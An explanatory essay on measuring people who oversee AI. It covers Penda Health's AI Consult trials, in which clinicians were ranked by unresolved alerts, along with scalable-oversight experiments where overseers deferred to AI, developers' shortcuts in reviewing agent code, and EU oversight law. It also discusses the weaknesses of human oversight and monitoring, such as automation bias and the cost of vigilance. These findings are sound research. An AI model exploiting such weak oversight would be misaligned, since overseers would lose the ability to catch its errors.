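The left-in-red rate is a kind of agreement rate that uses the AI's opinion as the reference answer. Suppose 40 of a clinician's 100 visits each produce one red alert, and three of those alerts are wrong, which is realistic given later evidence. A clinician who fixes the 37 real problems and rejects the three wrong alerts leaves 3% of visits in red. A clinician who gives in to all 40 alerts leaves 0% and so scores better, despite accepting three wrong alerts. The difference in scores is small as long as the AI is right this often.

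### What management did after the first month

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software only recorded the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 patient visits with 106 clinicians.

For the first month Penda trained the clinicians but did not press them to respond to alerts. Clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many visits in red as those who couldn't. In OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the explanation is that clinicians didn't know how important the alerts were. Managers checked the alerts, found most of them sound, and in March began a campaign:

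- Respected colleagues at each clinic and branch managers explained the tool and coached people individually.
- Training sessions went through real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert.
- Each clinician with AI Consult received their own left-in-red rate and was told which tenth of the group they fell into.
- Managers publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

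Many clinicians were surprised by their rank. The feedback they received was much like the kind that worked best in the Cochrane trials, which was individual and delivered by a colleague the doctor already knew.

| Share of visits | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, at the start | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, by the end | 20% | 40% |
| First alert red, at the start | 45% | 45–50% |
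| First alert red, by the end | 35% | 45–50% |

The improvement can't all be credited to the ranking, because Penda also fixed faults in AI Consult at about the time it began the campaign. In the first month, AI Consult had been slow and its red alerts had not always appeared on the screen, so some clinicians who seemed to ignore alerts may not have seen them in time.

One of those cases ended in the death of an infant who had come in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The AI produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. iAfrica reported that the clinician had ignored them, but Korom and colleagues say it is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements. A lawyer with only the log would probably also conclude that the clinician had ignored them.

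Not everyone responded to the campaign. The clinician at the tenth percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, but among those with the highest rates, the rate rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians were generally disengaged. They could also have been objecting quietly or have had good reasons to reject the alerts, and the rate doesn't show which. It also doesn't show whether the clinicians at zero were excellent or were accepting everything.

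### Better care or better notes?

Penda and OpenAI had physicians judge the results instead of relying on the AI's colours. The 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study's figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, so physicians still found fault with the treatment in nearly half of the visits where clinicians had the AI. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors had been 4%, which could have been chance.

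The physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Their kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, higher than the 0.11 in the radiologists' peer review but still low. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. The physicians rated the records blind, so OpenAI had little opportunity to tilt the comparison by choosing them.

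The physicians' ratings also show how good a measure the colours were.

| Part of the record | Error rate when left red | Left yellow | Left green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

A red for diagnosis or treatment was clearly some evidence of an error. But physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits left red for diagnosis, so a single red is weak evidence against a clinician. For tests, managers could not infer from the colour whether the clinician had made an error. The left-in-red rate still counted reds in all three areas as equally bad.

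It is unclear whether the clinicians gave better care or just recorded more of what they did. Those with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the gap grew once the campaign began. By the end, a typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. The physicians saw only the records, so a clinician who had always asked about a patient's earlier illnesses but now wrote the answers down would have counted as improved. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where better care is hardest to distinguish from better note-keeping.

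Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI models grade the records. GPT-4.1's grades showed 22% fewer treatment errors and 47% fewer history-taking errors with AI Consult, while the physicians' grades showed 13% and 32% fewer. The researchers raise Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians who had spent weeks working to avoid alerts from one OpenAI model may have written notes that another would grade more favorably.

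For diagnosis, though, the models and the physicians gave similar answers, and the physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions. Better writing alone can't easily explain that, because a prescription is a decision. The falling share of visits that began in red suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI pointed them out, although the AI assigned those ratings too. Most likely, the clinicians improved both their writing and their medical care, and the AI's figures overstate how much of the improvement was medical.

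When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered. Whether patients seek care elsewhere is also a doubtful guide to quality, because those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones.

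### What the clinicians said about it

At the end of the study, Penda's clinicians could fill in an anonymous survey. Of the 57 with AI Consult, 36 replied. All 36 said it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the improvement substantial.

This is good evidence that many clinicians found the tool useful, but poor evidence that they freely accepted being measured. The survey questions covered quality of care, satisfaction and whether clinicians would recommend the tool, but not the rankings. The 21 who didn't reply may include the people with the highest left-in-red rates. Penda, the employer running the survey, had also spent seven weeks praising those who heeded the alerts. Clinicians hadn't volunteered for the arrangement either; Penda assigned them to it as part of its own quality programme.

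Their written complaints were mostly specific. One clinician said that "the AI rates me red" for prescribing an injection, even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others mentioned drugs that weren't available locally, recommendations that kept changing, and too many prompts. We would expect critics worried about a bad measure to name faults like these. The first complaint's wording also suggests that the clinician saw red as a grade as well as a warning about the patient. Njeri, speaking in 2026, was warmer, likening the tool to "having a superior" who tells her when she could do better. She said its recommendations were helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. But a clinician who leaves an alert red is still marked down for it, even when the alert is correct but not worth acting on.

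### A trial without the campaign

A trial designed to test whether patients benefited began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital visit, a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases qualified, without knowing which group the clinician was in.

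Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI. Adjustment could reverse the direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of the 353 patients were in the AI group, and at another, only 90 of 675 were. Neither result shows a clear effect, and the adjusted one is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

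The researchers had optimistically planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, one of them, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Some clinicians in the new control group had probably used AI Consult in the first study, and anything they had learned from it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

The same six physicians did rate the care more highly with the AI. The odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% higher. But correct antibiotic use, diagnoses of high blood pressure and referrals of malnourished children were about the same in both groups. A hospital that scored its clinicians on rated records would have seen an improvement that it would not have seen by scoring them on outcomes.

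This time Penda added no incentives or enforcement to encourage use of the tool, though its ordinary audits and performance feedback continued. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 716 of the 1,000 decisions were unjustified. At least 289 of these must have been partial responses, because clinicians fully followed or outright rejected the advice in only 427 cases. A partial response may be enough to turn a red alert yellow, and the problem would then count as solved in the left-in-red rate.

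The two studies can't show that clinicians stop listening to the AI when nobody ranks them, because the studies measured their responses differently. The trial also didn't compare clinics that ranked their staff with clinics that didn't.

### Would doctors accept the same terms?

Korom and colleagues report that clinicians were surprised by their rankings but mention no protests. This fits the prediction that experts with less authority give in sooner. Clinical officers rank below physicians, and their employer, Penda, ran the clinics, set the alert thresholds, held the records and decided whom to praise. By contrast, the umpires had a union to bargain over QuesTec, and American radiologists had their own college to design their peer review.

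More senior clinicians might well react differently. Agweyu and colleagues' safety review cites a Google test with simulated patients, in which nurse practitioners and physician associates working with an AI appeared to do better than primary care physicians. The physicians were more confident in their diagnoses and treatment plans, but no more accurate. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that researchers still need to test whether the trial's findings hold in richer countries, where the standard of care is already high.

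Even at Penda, not every clinician can be counted as willing. The later trial required written consent from clinical officers, and Agweyu and colleagues excluded 570 patients whose clinician had not given it. Those clinicians may simply have been away when the researchers were collecting consent.

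## People who oversee AI systems today

In most AI oversight, people check the AI's work, unlike at Penda, where an AI checked the clinicians' work. These people differ in how much authority they have over the AI. Paid raters label or compare its answers, but the company that hired them decides whether to use their judgments. Experts who write or grade difficult tasks have more influence, because their answers become the standard the AI has to meet. Only staff with a legal or organisational duty to oversee a system can reject its output before it affects anyone.

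### Raters and questions with known answers

Raters often see a label that an AI has proposed and either accept or correct it. Companies mix in "gold" items, whose answers they already know, to find out which raters are careful. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, note that labelling systems use the results on these items to screen raters, weight their labels, and trigger bonuses or penalties.

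The long use of gold items is poor evidence that raters accept them. A rater who objects has little choice but to find other work, and no professional body negotiates the terms. Some raters have objected to how companies judged them. In 2008 Lilly Irani and Six Silberman asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, what they would put in a bill of rights. About half of the 67 who replied said that employers regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. Irani and Silberman then built Turkopticon, a site where workers could rate the employers. The workers mainly complained that they got no explanation and could not appeal. A company could offer both and still use gold items.

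Raters can also game the test. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in 2020 that workers who pooled information could recognise gold items, because companies reuse a limited stock of them. Workers could then answer those items carefully and rush the rest. The study showed that this is possible but doesn't establish that many raters do it.

### Experts who set the standard

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well AI answers questions about health. For the test, 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging replies in 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1, an AI model, decides whether each reply meets them. To check GPT-4.1, OpenAI compared its decisions with physicians' on some of the criteria, and compared the physicians with one another in the same way. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas.

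GDPval, also from OpenAI in 2025, covers work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. OpenAI did not consider the automated grader reliable enough to replace the professionals.

In both projects, members of the profession supplied the reference answers, which therefore have the usual weaknesses of an expert panel. Agreement with colleagues is also a harsh test of an individual. If GDPval had scored one professional by agreement with another, it would have marked the first wrong in almost three out of ten comparisons, even if the two were equally good.

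HealthBench also came close to measuring value added. Judged by criteria that other physicians had written, physicians were able to improve on replies from OpenAI's models of September 2024, but not on replies from the models of April 2025. These results are weak evidence of physicians' value on a ward, because an AI did the grading and writing chat replies isn't a normal part of a physician's job.

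### Checking an AI that knows more

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for people to check an AI more capable than they are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants estimated which of two answers was right, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also got a list of things to look into for each question, written by GPT-4.

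The AI was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the list were right on 73% and those without it on 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every AI answer without research. Participants also became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Many who found no contrary evidence took that as support for the AI's answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." The list was a weak aid, because specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions on the questions the AI got wrong were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

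An earlier experiment, which the 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* describes in full, let 192 people question a weaker model freely. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers caught more of its errors than the others did, but overall they were still no more accurate than the model.

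These results contradict a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to an AI outperformed both the AI and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts, they found that people did best on factual questions when they did not consult the AI. This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. That strategy helps only while people know things that the AI doesn't.

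The participants in both experiments were mostly laypeople, so specialists might do better. The same caution applies to the study by Xu and colleagues, in which individual volunteers were less accurate than GPT-5-mini on all nine sets of questions. A majority vote of the volunteers beat the AI on one set, which tested deception detection, but only by one question in 60.

### Developers who approve an agent's code

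Software developers are experts who can reject what their AI agents write. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits for the agent, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it while it worked.

Some developers reviewed the code thoroughly, and one said they read and approved every line. But the interviews also revealed four shortcuts. Developers judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd. And they trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit".

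The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. This is fair for a prototype that will never reach a customer, but less convincing for unfamiliar code, where developers defer most and are least able to notice a mistake. An approval log would look the same for a developer who defers and one who reads every line. Scoring could distinguish them, but a fault in code may take months to appear, and the same agent sometimes writes the tests that would reveal it sooner.

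### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine
- interpret the output correctly
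- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The later date would therefore cover many hospital tools that read scans.

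The Act requires the maker to declare the AI's accuracy and build in automatic logs, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how accurate overseers are. A hospital could therefore comply while knowing how often the AI is wrong but not whether its radiologists improve or worsen the results. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In most uses, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must record who they were. An employer could use that record to score them, though the Act doesn't require it.

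In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so requiring oversight gives false assurance. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, point to the person in charge of checking it, and blame that person when it fails. Green wanted agencies to show evidence, before they adopt an algorithm, that the proposed oversight works.

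The experiments on weaker overseers support Green's doubts. Green's remedy also requires measurement, but a trial could provide the evidence without scoring named individuals, by comparing the AI alone with the AI and a team of overseers. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece, comes closer to individual testing. It proposes that the law require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just a reviewer's presence.

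Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, agree that untested oversight can become symbolic and turn overseers into scapegoats, but they leave open how to evaluate it. Their framework reveals two kinds of useful work that a value-added score would miss. Some overseers take over when the system breaks down, and their score on an ordinary day doesn't show whether they could. Others report a recurring fault so that the developer can fix it. This may prevent more harm than correcting the fault case by case, but it leaves the overseer with fewer errors to earn credit for correcting.

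### Vigilance costs more as errors become rarer

Even a willing overseer could fairly object that closely checking a very accurate AI almost never turns up an error. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the employer's side of this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their argument, motivating people to look for the AI's errors costs more as those errors become rarer, so a rational manager might delay a better AI, prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert, or drop human review and accept occasional failures.

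Yin and colleagues express the problem mathematically. Let p be the AI's error rate. An overseer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs them c(e), and catches an AI error with probability q(e). Effort makes a difference only when the AI is wrong, so if the employer pays R for each correct final answer, effort adds R × p × q(e) to the overseer's expected pay.

In Yin and colleagues' simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so the overseer's best choice is e = Rp. For the overseer to catch half the errors, the employer must set R so that Rp = 0.5. R is therefore 10 if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 50 if 1%, and 500 if 0.1%. Almost all of that money pays for answers that the AI would have got right anyway. Yin and colleagues prove that under every payment rule based only on accuracy, including rules that check a random sample of cases, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows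 without limit as p approaches zero.

Their solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus for each one the overseer corrects. If a share s of cases contains a planted error and the bonus is b, the overseer chooses e = sb, whatever the AI's own error rate. With planted errors in 5% of cases and a bonus of 10, the overseer again catches half of them. The average cost is 0.25 per case, compared with 9.75 under accuracy pay when the AI is wrong 5% of the time.

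In the model, effort never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, but real overseers often change correct answers to wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, an overseer could collect every bonus by always overriding the AI. The employer would also have to penalise wrong overrides and make the planted errors hard to recognise.

Planting errors in the AI's output would partly answer the fairness objection. If the AI makes no mistakes in a month, its overseer's value added can't rise above zero, but the overseer could still show they were paying attention by catching the planted errors. But overseers would have to accept hidden tests in their daily work.

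Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best arrangement in their study let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This would spare overseers much fruitless checking, but nobody would catch the AI's confident mistakes.

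Checking everything can also be demoralising. In the staged marking task from *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had less than 15 seconds for each of 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. Nobody was scoring the participants, and a poor score could have added to their frustration.

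### Losing the skill to check

Overseers can also object that an employer who gives their work to an AI and later scores them against it is partly responsible for how they score. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such an AI. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after. The true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Catherine Menon,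 a computer scientist, told the Science Media Centre that this was the first real-world evidence of possible skill loss from AI in diagnostic colonoscopy.

According to the review, the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection when AI is not used.

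A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

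| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, these doctors were about as good after the AI was removed as before it was introduced, so they had neither lost skill nor learned from it. The Norwegian results make it unlikely that either group's odds of finding a growth fell by as much as the 31% in the Polish study. But the Norwegian study had only 13 doctors, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors had also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

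The evidence that skill fades is therefore mixed, at least over months. Over a career the risk may be greater, and it could grow as the AI improves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this by assuming that people learn from cases where the AI fails and lose skill on cases they leave to it. Let h be the share of cases a person works through without relying on the AI, π the AI's failure rate, φ the rate of learning from failures and γ the rate of forgetting. Skill holds steady or grows if φπh ≥ γ(1 − h), so the smallest sufficient share is

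h = γ / (φπ + γ)

If learning is ten times as fast as forgetting, a person must work through half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. The paper likewise concludes that radiologists would have to read more than 90% of scans without decisive help from the AI, which would defeat most of the purpose of buying it.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking answers that turn out to be right. In a version of the paper's model where they do learn from this, a better AI still requires more practice, but the required shares are much lower. If people learn half as much from checking a correct answer as from diagnosing a failure, the shares in the same example fall to about 15% and 17%. A hospital could manage that by setting aside regular sessions without the AI. Those sessions would also measure each doctor's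 accuracy alone, which would help the hospital distinguish lost skill from lack of effort.

### Has anyone tested acceptance?

None of these studies directly tested whether overseers would accept being scored against the AI they supervise. The experiments with volunteers measured accuracy and confidence, the developers described how they review code, and the workshop participants discussed what they wanted from a screen display. In the colonoscopy trial, doctors agreed to let researchers use their registry data, which is different from letting an employer grade them. Penda came closest, but it ranked its clinicians on unresolved alerts, not on who had been right.

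Researchers could test acceptance directly by offering to score working overseers, with real consequences, and recording who agreed, who refused and how their overrides changed. They would randomly vary the terms, which could include who chose the reference answers, who saw the results and whether pay depended on them.
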